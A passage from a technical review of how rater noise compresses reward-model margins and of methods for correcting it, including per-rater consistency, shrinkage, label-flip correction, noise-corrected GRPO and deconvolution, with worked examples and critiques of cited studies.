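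| Errors with a spread of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.25 |

Compression alone hurts only the drift-penalised solution. Random errors alone hurt only the other two, though they also make the model move 25% further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, for the same gain under the drift-penalised solution.

### Variation between identically trained reward models

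One way to estimate the errors in a reward model's scores is to train several copies and measure how much their scores differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings. In each of four test categories, the median variance of the ten scores for a single answer was above 3.8, which is a standard deviation of about 2. The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers also varied substantially across models, so different zero points don't fully explain the variance.

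The ten models shared one network. The researchers trained it, froze it, and attached ten small output layers, which they trained in parallel for half a pass through the data. For layers this simple, the standard training loss has no misleading local minima, so much of the disagreement may reflect random starting values that brief training didn't erase. All ten layers were also trained on the same votes, so a vote recorded backwards would skew them all, and their disagreement would not reveal it. Measuring the error from rater noise would require training each copy on fresh votes about the same pairs.

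Banerjee and colleagues used the disagreement to make training more cautious by penalizing drift more strongly on answers whose scores varied more. They trained 80 copies of the small language model GPT-2 with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the new one. A larger reward model scored 29% of the first set below the starting model, compared with 5% of the second, while the two sets' average scores were about the same. Pessimistic versions of best-of-n, which the next section covers, also mark down answers with uncertain scores.

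A penalty that makes training more cautious where reward scores have high variance limits over-rewarding but can worsen under-rewarding. In the optimal solution under this penalty, each reward is weighted in inverse proportion to its variance. If the reward margins for tax-law answers are half as large as they should be, and the scores there have twice the variance of scores elsewhere, training favors better tax-law answers only a quarter as strongly as it should.

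## Estimating noise for each rater, group or comparison

A standard reward model compresses margins because it assumes every vote is equally noisy. Researchers have tried to drop this assumption by estimating the noise in each rater, group or vote and using the estimates in training. Whether this restores the margins depends on where the estimate enters the loss.

### Weighting votes and rescaling margins

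Suppose the true gap between two tax-law answers is 2 and the raters have β = 0.5, so 73.1% of them vote for the better answer. If developers know β, they can include it in the formula, which predicts a vote share of σ(0.5 × margin). Training matches the predicted share to 73.1%, so 0.5 × margin equals 1, and the fitted margin is 2, the true gap.

Developers could instead keep the standard formula and multiply the loss on every tax-law vote by 0.5. The votes would then count for less, but halving the loss at every margin leaves its lowest point at a margin of 1, which is still half the true margin.

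Weights do help when consistent and inconsistent raters vote on the same pair, because the network must then fit one margin to both. In the earlier pool, half the raters had β = 1 and half had β = 0.5, and a true gap of 2 gave a fitted margin of 1.42. Giving the inconsistent raters' votes a weight of 0.5 raises the margin to 1.59, and a weight of 0.25 raises it to 1.74. It reaches 2 only at a weight of zero, which discards half the data. If the formula includes each rater's β, the fitted margin is 2 and every vote contributes.

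*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that no set of fixed weights can reproduce the effect of a β that varies between pairs. The proof is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself. The "reward" of an answer is how much more likely the model has become to give it, on a logarithmic scale. When β multiplies the margin inside the loss, a vote pushes the margin in its favour with strength β × σ(−β × margin). A weight w that multiplies the whole loss changes that strength to w × σ(−margin). To match β = 0.5, w would have to rise with the margin, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 1.13 at 2 and 3.31 at 4.

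He and colleagues give important pairs more influence in training. Three language models rated how much the answers in each of 59,960 pairs differed and how confident they were that the label was right. The product of the two ratings determined the DPO parameter β for each pair, within a range of 0.03 to 0.3. The method beat ordinary DPO on length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores for two of the four language models trained.

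The product mixes large differences that are hard to see with differences that are small, and the two call for opposite treatment. A low β suits the first kind, because it implies a larger gap for the same vote share, but it exaggerates the gap between answers that are close. With enough votes, a pair with β = 0.03 would end up with ten times the gap of a pair with β = 0.3 and the same vote share, even if the only difference was a minor one in style.

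### Consistency by background

The model that Liu, Lu and Sun fitted to PRISM has β inside the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(x) × (r(A) − r(B))).

Here x is the rater's background, including age, education, religion and experience with chatbots. The reward is a weighted sum of 2,048 features that an existing language model extracts from the text, and β is a weighted sum of the background variables.

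Doubling every β and halving every reward leaves every prediction unchanged, so the votes don't determine the scale of either. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore set the coefficient of one background variable to 1 and estimate the others. This works only if no combination of the other variables reproduces that one; otherwise, changing their coefficients could still rescale every β.

Finding the best rewards is easy when β is known, and so is finding the best β when the rewards are known, but finding both at once is not. The algorithm makes a small adjustment to the rewards with β fixed, then one to β with the rewards fixed, and repeats. It provably converges to the true values if it starts close enough to them.

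They turned PRISM's ratings into 42,306 comparisons and trained on 80% of them. These are some of the estimated differences in β from the baseline group:

| Rater characteristic | Difference in β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Aged 35–44 | +0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Lives in the US | +0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
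| Never married | +0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 |
| Male | +0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

If a baseline rater has β = 1, a rater aged 55 to 64 has β = 1.28. At a true gap of 2, the first would choose the better answer 88% of the time and the second 93%. This difference in β is much smaller than in most of the examples above, which halve β.

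The intervals are probably too narrow. The formula behind them assumes that all comparisons are independent, but PRISM's roughly 1,500 raters each supplied 28 comparisons on average, and several of these can come from the same prompt. The precision of an estimate for an age group depends more on how many people in it took part than on how many comparisons they made. A difference as small as 0.009 may well be due to chance.

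Liu, Lu and Sun also used the uncertainty in the rewards in a pessimistic version of best-of-n, which subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each score and keeps the answer with the highest result. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and judged the choices with a stronger reward model. Across four variants of best-of-n and five values of n, the pessimistic version did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

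Pessimism raised the best-of-n score only slightly, from 294.7 to 299.8 with 40 candidates and from 244.3 to 249.7 with 128. It hardly slowed the decline between 40 and 128 candidates, which looks like the winner's curse. The plain and pessimistic versions used the same reward model, so the experiment tests whether pessimism helps, not whether estimating β improved the rewards.

The larger limitation for studying unequal noise between topics is that β depended only on who voted, so a rater had the same β on tax law as on cookery. Adding the topic to x would run into the identification problem described earlier.

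### A scale for each rater

People use the 100-point scales of PRISM and PluriHarms differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a line for each rater:

score = slope × reward + offset + error.

The reward comes from a single model trained on everyone's preferences. The offset shows how generous a rater is, and the slope shows how far apart the rater places two answers whose rewards differ by one unit.

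A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average of all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values between raters and V is the error variance of this rater's estimate. The average gets the remaining weight, 1 − ω. Statisticians call this empirical-Bayes shrinkage, because the data themselves determine how strongly to shrink.

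In PRISM, offsets vary between raters with a variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. Single ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 23.5 points and so a variance of about 552. The error variance of an offset based on n ratings is therefore roughly 552/n. Suppose a rater's scores average 20 points higher than the overall line predicts:

| Number of ratings | Error variance V | Weight ω on the rater's own estimate | Offset after shrinkage |
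|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92 | 0.56 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 28 | 0.81 | 16.1 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.95 | 19.1 |

With six ratings, the likely error in a rater's estimated generosity is almost as large as the typical difference between raters, so the method reduces the estimate by nearly half.

Raj tested the method on held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM raters. The typical prediction error was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater and 23.33 with shrinkage. Shrinkage thus reduced the error by 8.58% from the common line. The reduction was 5.88% when the test ratings came from conversations not used to fit the method, and 9.66% on PluriHarms. The method needs at least five ratings per rater to beat the common line, while separate lines without shrinkage need about 20.

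Most of this gain has little to do with the reward model. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and this kind of gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. Offsets matter when developers train on ratings, but they cancel when the same rater compares two answers.

The method also leaves the reward model unchanged. Any line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both before and after the correction. A rater's slope is the same on every topic, so the method cannot restore tax-law margins relative to cookery margins.

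A rater's slope can be shallow for reasons other than noise. Random picks make it shallower, but so might avoiding the ends of the scale or caring about things that the shared reward leaves out. Raj found that slopes on PRISM differed mainly because raters had different values, and much less because of noise in their ratings.

Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual calibration. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency predicted the slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. The group differences in β concern a different quantity, so this result doesn't contradict them. But if background predicts β as weakly as it predicts slopes and offsets, a model that assigns β by background will miss most of the variation between people.

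### A variance for each answer

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, attach the noise to the answer instead of the rater. Their reward model outputs two numbers for each answer, a mean r and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A 60–40 vote can now come from a small difference in means or from a large difference with large standard deviations.

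Different means and standard deviations can produce the same share of votes. If two answers' means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, 92% of votes favour the better answer, and the share is the same if the means differ by 4 and both standard deviations are 2. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number never changes a prediction. Fang and colleagues prove this for one number applied to the whole dataset, but since raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the number could differ between prompts.

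Their solution is to ask two further questions about single answers: is it above a low bar, and is it above a high bar? Call the bars t₁ and t₂. The share of judgements that place an answer above a bar t is Φ((r − t)/s). One bar gives only the ratio (r − t)/s, but two bars give two equations for the two unknowns. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two shares, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁.

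Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84.1% of judgements place a cookery answer above the low bar and 50% place it above the high one. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. If the shares for a tax-law answer are 69.1% and 50%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. Provided that the bars mean the same thing on both topics, the answers are equally good, but judgements of the tax-law answer are twice as noisy. Comparisons lack this kind of information.

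Existing datasets rarely contain such judgements, so Fang and colleagues generated them with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with language models acting as judges. They trained on four datasets in which people or AI judges had disagreed: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The versions with bars generally had the best accuracy and calibration. The table gives some of the accuracies on RewardBench and on another benchmark, PPE-P:

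| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P | PersonalLLM, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on majority votes | 75.9% | 77.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Mean and variance, no bars | 73.2% | 78.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Mean and variance, bars from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 61.2% |
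| Mean and variance, bars from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 61.4% | 60.8% |

A variance without bars brought no clear benefit, as the theory predicts. The Bradley-Terry model also had smaller margins when trained on vote shares than on majority votes, so disagreement compresses margins in practice.

The improvement from the bars is harder to interpret, because the bar labels also contained information from strong AI models about which answers are good. The models in the first three rows were trained without that information, and they might have improved with it even without a variance. The labels also contain no human noise. The theory requires them to vary as the raters' judgements do, but Skywork always gives the same answer the same score. The standard deviation the network learns must therefore partly reflect how hard Skywork's score is to predict. Asking several people the two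 questions would be a better test of the idea.

Fang and colleagues got better answers in best-of-n by selecting on a low quantile of the reward, which in effect subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation s from the mean r. This favours answers that everyone finds acceptable. At the 10% quantile, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −0.6, and an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.4. If noise is high because quality is hard to see, this rule under-rewards the better answer more than compression does, because it ranks the better answer below the worse one.

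### Reliability of single votes

Other methods estimate how likely each vote is to be right. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each rater a reliability η, the probability that the recorded vote matches the rater's noise-free preference. This is 1 minus the flip rate. If p is the probability the model currently gives to the chosen answer, the vote is correct with probability

w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)).

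Training counts the vote as a fraction w for the chosen answer and 1 − w for the rejected one. The rater's new η is the average w of all their votes, and the cycle repeats. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability of only 20%, a vote from a rater with an η of 0.9 has a w of 69% and still counts mainly for the chosen answer. With an η of 0.6, w is 27%, and the vote counts mainly for the rejected answer.

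This method includes the flip rate in the predicted vote share, so it can in principle restore large gaps that flips have compressed. Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the true reliability, but only if the model predicts the noise-free preferences correctly. In tests with planted errors, a small model's estimates stayed close to the true values. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, the method raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.7% to 41.1%.

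Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training, from the votes alone. For each rater, they fit a table of how often that person answers "A", "tie" or "B" for each possible true label. The algorithm estimates the true labels, fits the tables to them, uses the tables to improve the label estimates, and repeats. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If ties are impossible and A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of B are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, even though most of the raters chose A.

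They then multiply the loss on each pair by a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree. The weight is outside the formula, so it doesn't rescale margins. It is also mild, ranging from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote in the version with the main results.

On MultiPref, the full method raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. New labels without weights gave 37.5%, and weights without new labels gave 35.8%, so most of the gain came from the labels. One reason may be that relabeling raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, and Huang and colleagues discarded all tied pairs. Larger margins after this filter would not prove that the filter had removed compression, for the same reason as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, who discarded pairs with small margins.

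Reliability can also depend on the question. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) proposed adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well a rater's vote is expected to match the rater's true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to err, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. We would expect this if raters often miss factual errors and a low β on such pairs restores the weight that accuracy lost. But the method depends on a good estimate of difficulty. If the true β is 0.5 and developers assume 0.25, the reward model learns a margin of 4 for a true gap of 2 and over-rewards the noisy topic.

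Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge each vote. It estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as thinking a detailed story more probable than a simple one. They then set

β = σ(k × (θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls.

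They tested this on CogBias, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias, with simulated votes that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. After training, the language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1. Other fixed values did no better, because a fixed β changes the size of a margin but the answer the majority prefers still ranks first.

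The new method reverses the order because β depends on which answer the rater chose. Suppose votes for the correct answer get β = 0.98 and votes for the biased one get β = 0.02. The few correct votes then outweigh the many biased ones, and the fitted margin is about 3.5 in favour of the correct answer. But the formula gives the two possible votes probabilities of 97% and 48%. These add up to 145%, so the formula no longer describes how people vote, and the margin reflects which votes the judge suspects of bias instead of a true gap. Although β is inside the formula, it acts much like a weight. To rescale margins correctly, β must depend only on things settled before the vote, such as the rater and the question.

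Overruling a shared error requires outside knowledge of which answer is wrong, which here comes from the judge. Accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than in training with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct judgements that pointed the wrong way.

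### When a minority looks noisy

These reliability estimates all compare a rater's votes with something like other people's votes, a shared reward or a language model's labels, rather than with the same rater's repeated votes. A careful rater with unusual preferences will therefore look unreliable.

Suppose 20% of raters agree with the majority on most pairs but prefer longer answers, while the majority prefers shorter ones. Every rater has a reward gap of 2 in favour of the answer they prefer and votes with β = 1. Standard training gives the shorter answer a margin of 0.99. If a model with β inside the formula assigns the minority β = 0.5 because its votes fit the shared reward badly, the margin rises to 1.46. The average of all raters' gaps is 1.2, so the margin was too small before the correction and is too large after it, because the minority's preferences now count for less.

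The method of Cao and colleagues can also cancel or reverse a minority rater's vote. If a rater with η = 0.8 votes for the longer answer and the model gives that answer a probability of 20%, w is 50%, and the vote supports neither answer. If the rater disagrees with the majority so often that η falls below 0.5, and the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, a vote for one answer becomes evidence against it. Cao and colleagues found a sizeable tail of low-reliability raters in MultiPref, but their method cannot show how many were careless.

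Huang and colleagues reply that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer. But training still discards or reverses votes that conflict with the summary. The researchers also found that most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few pairs. Shrinkage would help by pulling those scores towards the average until more votes came in.

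Shrinkage can misrepresent unusual raters. Raj reports that it helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. A rater with a true offset of 20 points and only six ratings will get an estimated offset of 11 on average. If under-represented groups contribute fewer ratings, the method will misrepresent them most. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where extreme views matter.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it risks paternalism to let a language model overrule what people say they want. Their defence is that they limit the method to biases psychologists have documented for decades. This seems sound for errors in judging probability, which most people would want corrected once someone explained them. It wouldn't justify a model that treated a preference for caution or a certain tone as a bias.

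Developers could reduce the problem by asking some raters the same questions twice, though this cannot reveal mistakes that a rater makes both times. Raters who repeat their votes but disagree with the majority should keep a high β, and they need a separate reward, either their own or their group's. Raters who contradict themselves should get a low β.

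## Removing known noise: label correction and deconvolution

If developers know how often votes are wrong, they can calculate the share of votes an answer would have received without the errors, and use that share to calculate the correct margin. The arithmetic is simple, but a small mistake in the assumed error rate can make the corrected margin less accurate than the uncorrected one.

### Undoing label flips

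With a flip rate of ε, the recorded share of votes for an answer is ε + (1 − 2ε) × p true. Solving for the true share gives

p true = (p observed − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

In the earlier example, a 25% flip rate reduced a true margin of 2 to 0.80, because only 69% of the recorded votes favoured the better answer. The formula corrects 0.69 to (0.69 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.88, and the log-odds of 0.88 give the true margin of 2.

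The table shows what happens if the true flip rate is 25% but developers assume a slightly different one.

| True gap | Recorded share | Margin if they assume 20% | Margin if they assume 25% | Margin if they assume 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 74.1% | 2.2 | 4.0 | No finite margin |

In the last cell, the formula gives a true share of 110%. A network trained with that flip rate would increase the margin without limit.

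Overestimating the flip rate therefore does more harm than underestimating it by the same amount, because too high a rate over-rewards good answers on the noisy topic, whereas too low a rate still removes part of the compression. Developers who are unsure of the rate should choose a value near the low end of the plausible range.

The correction also magnifies random error in the vote share, doubling it at a flip rate of 25%. With 100 votes, even if the correction uses exactly the right flip rate, a typical error in the recorded share would give a corrected margin of 1.3 or 3.6 instead of 2.

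Each topic needs its own flip rate. Suppose the true gap is 2 on both tax law and cookery, with flip rates of 25% and 5%. Without correction, the margins are 0.80 and 1.68. If developers correct both topics using the average rate of 15%, the margins become 1.22 and 4.56. Tax-law margins go from about half the size of cookery margins to about a quarter, even though the assumed average was right.

If errors are more likely in one direction, the formula becomes (p observed − α₀) / (1 − α₀ − α₁), with α₀ and α₁ defined as before. In the earlier example, hurried raters chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, with α₀ = 30% and α₁ = 10%. The formula gives (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%, which removes the unearned reward for length. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI judges and estimates both error rates from answers that people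 have also labelled.

The formula is only correct when noise flips labels. If raters are instead inattentive, with β = 0.5, assuming a flip rate of about 20% would correct a gap of 2 perfectly but turn a gap of 4 into an impossible share of 113%. For these raters, developers should divide the margin by β.

### Estimating a flip rate from the text

Most pairs have only one vote, so there is no vote share to correct. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, put the flip rate into the training loss instead. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, predicts the recorded vote with probability

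(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p),

where p is the probability of a vote for that answer without flips. Fitting this formula to many votes has the same effect as correcting their shares.

The flip rate ε varies from pair to pair. A small logistic model estimates it from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the language model, and the rewards that model currently assigns them. The method needs no clean labels. It trains the flip-rate model first and then alternates between training the two models.

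In effect, the method discounts votes that contradict what the language model has learned. With ε = 0.25, a vote to which the model assigns 50% probability changes the margin half as strongly as in ordinary DPO, and a vote to which it assigns 5% probability changes the margin 9% as strongly. This helps when the model's predictions are right, but it makes the model's early mistakes harder to correct.

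Xu and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels in the UltraFeedback dataset. With 40% of the labels flipped, a small language model trained this way ranked the better answer higher in 70.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 54.1% for the best alternative. However, they chose which labels to flip by a fixed rule based on features of the text, flipping every pair above a threshold. A model can learn and reverse such a rule, but it could not do this with a rater's random guesses. Accuracy was higher with 30% of labels flipped (71.0%) than with 10% (67.2%), which suggests that the planted errors were easy to recognise.

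On the original labels, accuracy rose from 68.2% with ordinary DPO to 73.1%, but the win rate against the starting model stayed at about 67%. The higher accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method found the real labelling errors.

The identification problem also remains. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right preferences if the flip rates are known, and the flip rates if the preferences are known, but they don't prove that it can recover both from the votes alone.

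### Correcting rewards during training

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the correction at a later stage, to the errors that a reward model makes rather than those of raters. They use mathematics and coding tasks, where an answer is right or wrong, and convert the reward model's score into a verdict of 1 or 0. They then replace each verdict with

(verdict − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

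On average, the result equals the true verdict.

To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the problems and made half of the correct answers incorrect by changing numbers or adding bugs. For one set of school mathematics problems, this gave 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of the incorrect answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. A reward model for code accepted 53% of the incorrect answers. These rates may be too optimistic, since altered numbers could be easier to spot than a language model's natural mistakes.

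With Dr. GRPO, the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 points in code. The largest gain was from 52.5% to 59.2%.

El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all the prompts in a task. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number (1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM). Developers could get the same update by reducing the drift penalty by 41% and taking larger steps. A single pair of rates therefore can't change the balance between topics.

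Using separate error rates for each topic could change the balance between topics. Errors multiply the average update from a prompt by 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate. If this factor is 0.5 for tax law and 0.9 for cooking, dividing each topic's rewards by its own factor restores the balance. The researchers leave rates that vary by prompt to future work.

In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the correction completely, so the researchers also replaced the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without reward errors. This raised accuracy by about 3 points with both reward models. They also tried the correction without the replacement, which by their own algebra should change nothing. But accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They take the fall as evidence that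 the replacement is necessary, but it looks more like chance variation between training runs, in which case only their largest gains are clearly real.

### Removing noise from ratings

The equivalent method for ratings on a long scale is deconvolution. Suppose that each recorded rating W is the true value X plus noise U that doesn't depend on X:

W = X + U.

The noise spreads the ratings out and blurs their distribution. Deconvolution uses the distribution of the noise, U, to recover the distribution of the noise-free ratings, X.

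We can describe any distribution as a combination of waves. Long waves give its broad shape, and short waves give details such as narrow peaks. A distribution's characteristic function lists the strength of each wave. Adding independent noise multiplies the strength of each wave by the strength of the same wave in the noise, so we can recover X by dividing:

characteristic function of X = characteristic function of W / characteristic function of U.

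Noise almost erases the short waves, so restoring them means dividing by a number close to zero. If the noise is normal with variance v, a wave of length L keeps a fraction exp(−2π²v / L²) of its strength. The table shows how much the division must magnify each wave on a 100-point scale.

| Length of wave | Noise variance 100 | Noise variance 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 points | 1.6 times | 4.5 times |
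| 31 points | 7.4 times | 400 times |
| 21 points | 90 times | 730,000 times |

The division magnifies sampling error by the same factor. With 10,000 ratings, the measured strength of each wave has a random error of about 0.01, where 1 is the greatest possible strength. Multiplying by 90 raises the error to 0.9, which hides the wave. At a noise variance of 100, the shortest wave that 10,000 ratings can reveal is about 21 points long. A million ratings would only reduce this to about 17 points.

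Fan (1991) proved in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problems* that no method can avoid this difficulty, and that smoother noise makes deconvolution harder. Normal noise is among the smoothest kinds. According to Fan's 1988 technical report on the same problem, the error under normal noise shrinks only with a power of log n, where n is the number of observations. For a true distribution with two well-behaved derivatives, halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of ratings, for example from 1,000 to a million. With double exponential noise, whose distribution has a sharp peak, halving the error requires only about 23 times as many ratings.

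These limits apply to the detailed shape of the distribution. Its variance is much easier to recover, because the variance of X equals the variance of W minus the variance of U.

### How repeated ratings reveal the noise

Deconvolution requires knowing the noise distribution, which developers can estimate by having raters score the same answer twice. The true value cancels out of the difference between the two scores, leaving only noise. Half the average squared difference is the noise variance.

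The differences between repeated ratings of the same item can also reveal the shape of the noise. *On deconvolution with repeated measurements* (Delaigle, Hall and Meister, 2008) shows how to recover it if the noise is symmetric and its characteristic function never reaches zero. A few repeats per item are enough. For some kinds of noise that are less smooth than normal noise, and if the true distribution is smooth enough, only the total number of ratings matters in large samples. Rating 5,000 answers twice then works about as well as rating 10,000 answers once with the noise distribution already known. However, a rater who remembers the first score may repeat it, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

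Unequal noise requires a different formula. *Density estimation with heteroscedastic error* (Delaigle and Meister, 2008) points out that methods designed for equal noise can give the wrong distribution even with unlimited data. Dividing each rating's contribution by its own noise factor and then averaging would instead let the noisiest ratings dominate the error.

Their solution gives each rating less weight on the waves that its noise has erased. If two groups have noise variances of 100 and 300, a rating from the noisier group gets 37% of the weight of one from the other group on waves 63 points long, and less than 2% on waves 31 points long. The noisier ratings therefore help determine the broad shape but hardly affect the details.

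This method assumes the true values in both groups have the same distribution. That may be reasonable if careful and careless raters score random samples of the same answers. It is less plausible if the groups are answers about tax law and answers about cookery, so developers would have to deconvolve each topic separately.

Delaigle and Meister also prove that a small minority of very precise measurements can overcome the slow convergence caused by normally distributed noise, though their number must grow with the size of the dataset. Developers could obtain such measurements by averaging many ratings of the same answer.

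A literature search found no published use of deconvolution on reward model data. The closest work is *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), which treats the scores from an AI judge as a mixture determined by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each score to answers whose true score is 1, 2 and so on. This approach suits short rating scales, where the noise depends on the true value and W = X + U doesn't hold.

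The earlier rater, for example, picks a number from 1 to 5 at random 30% of the time, which adds 6 percentage points to the share of every score. If 60% of the answers on a topic deserve a 5, the rater gives a 5 to 0.7 × 60% + 6% = 48% of them. Subtracting 6 points and dividing by 0.7 recovers the 60%.

### A single rating and the whole distribution

Suppose ratings in two groups both have a variance of 400, but the noise variance is 100 in the first group and 300 in the second. The true values then have variances of 300 and 100. If an answer's rating is 20 points above the group's average, the best linear estimate of its true value is

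20 × 300/400 = 15 points above average in the first group, and

20 × 100/400 = 5 points above average in the second.

This is the same kind of shrinkage that Raj applied to raters. Shrinkage estimates the value of one answer, whereas deconvolution estimates how the values of all the answers are distributed. The two can give very different impressions of a group. The table shows the share of answers more than 20 points above average, assuming the true values and the noise are normally distributed.

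| Which values are counted | Noise variance 100 | Noise variance 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ratings | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| True values, which deconvolution estimates | 12.4% | 2.3% |
| Ratings after shrinkage | 9.1% | Almost none |

Recorded ratings overestimate the number of excellent answers, and shrunk ratings underestimate it. Deconvolution gives the right number but can't show which answers are excellent.

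Shrinkage is useful when developers select answers by their ratings, because it offsets the winner's curse, which would otherwise favour the noisier group.

However, shrunk ratings are poor training targets for a reward model. A model fitted to the recorded ratings by least squares already averages out this kind of noise, as long as the ends of the scale don't distort the ratings. Shrinking the ratings first would multiply the margins by 0.75 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, creating the compression that developers wanted to avoid.

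### Checking a sample of the labels

Developers can also measure noise by having experts carefully judge a small random sample of the pairs. The simplest measure is how often the recorded votes disagree with the experts, but it includes raters' own mistakes as well as flipped votes. At a true gap of 2, careful raters with β = 1 choose the worse answer 12% of the time. If the form also flips a quarter of the votes, 31% of the recorded votes will disagree with a perfect expert. Using 31% as the flip rate would correct the vote share to 100% and the margin to infinity.

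A better way to estimate the flip rate is to use pairs in which one answer is obviously better. At a true gap of 6, careful raters choose the worse answer only 0.2% of the time, so nearly all the wrong votes must be flips. This assumes that flips are as common on obvious pairs as on others.

The sample also has to be fairly large. If 300 obvious pairs show a flip rate of 25%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 30%, and a recorded share of 69% could mean a margin anywhere from 1.5 to 3.6. With 1,000 pairs, the margin could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5. Developers would need a sample this large for every topic they want to correct.

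It may be better to use the expert labels directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) compared two ways to measure a language model's accuracy: checking a sample of its answers by hand, and correcting an AI judge's verdicts with error rates estimated from human labels. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the second method needed fewer human labels for only 6 of 56 combinations of model and judge, even with free, unlimited verdicts. More verdicts can't compensate for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Similarly, developers who only want to know how often raters prefer longer answers by mistake could ask experts to check a random sample of comparisons.

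Correction is more useful for training a reward model, which takes far more labels than experts can provide. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small clean sample to estimate two flip rates for every answer, one for each direction of error. A network first predicts the rates and uses them to correct the noisy labels. The method then matches the answers with similar ones in the clean sample and adjusts the rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones. Finally, it trains the reward model with a loss that on average equals the loss on clean labels if the rates are right.

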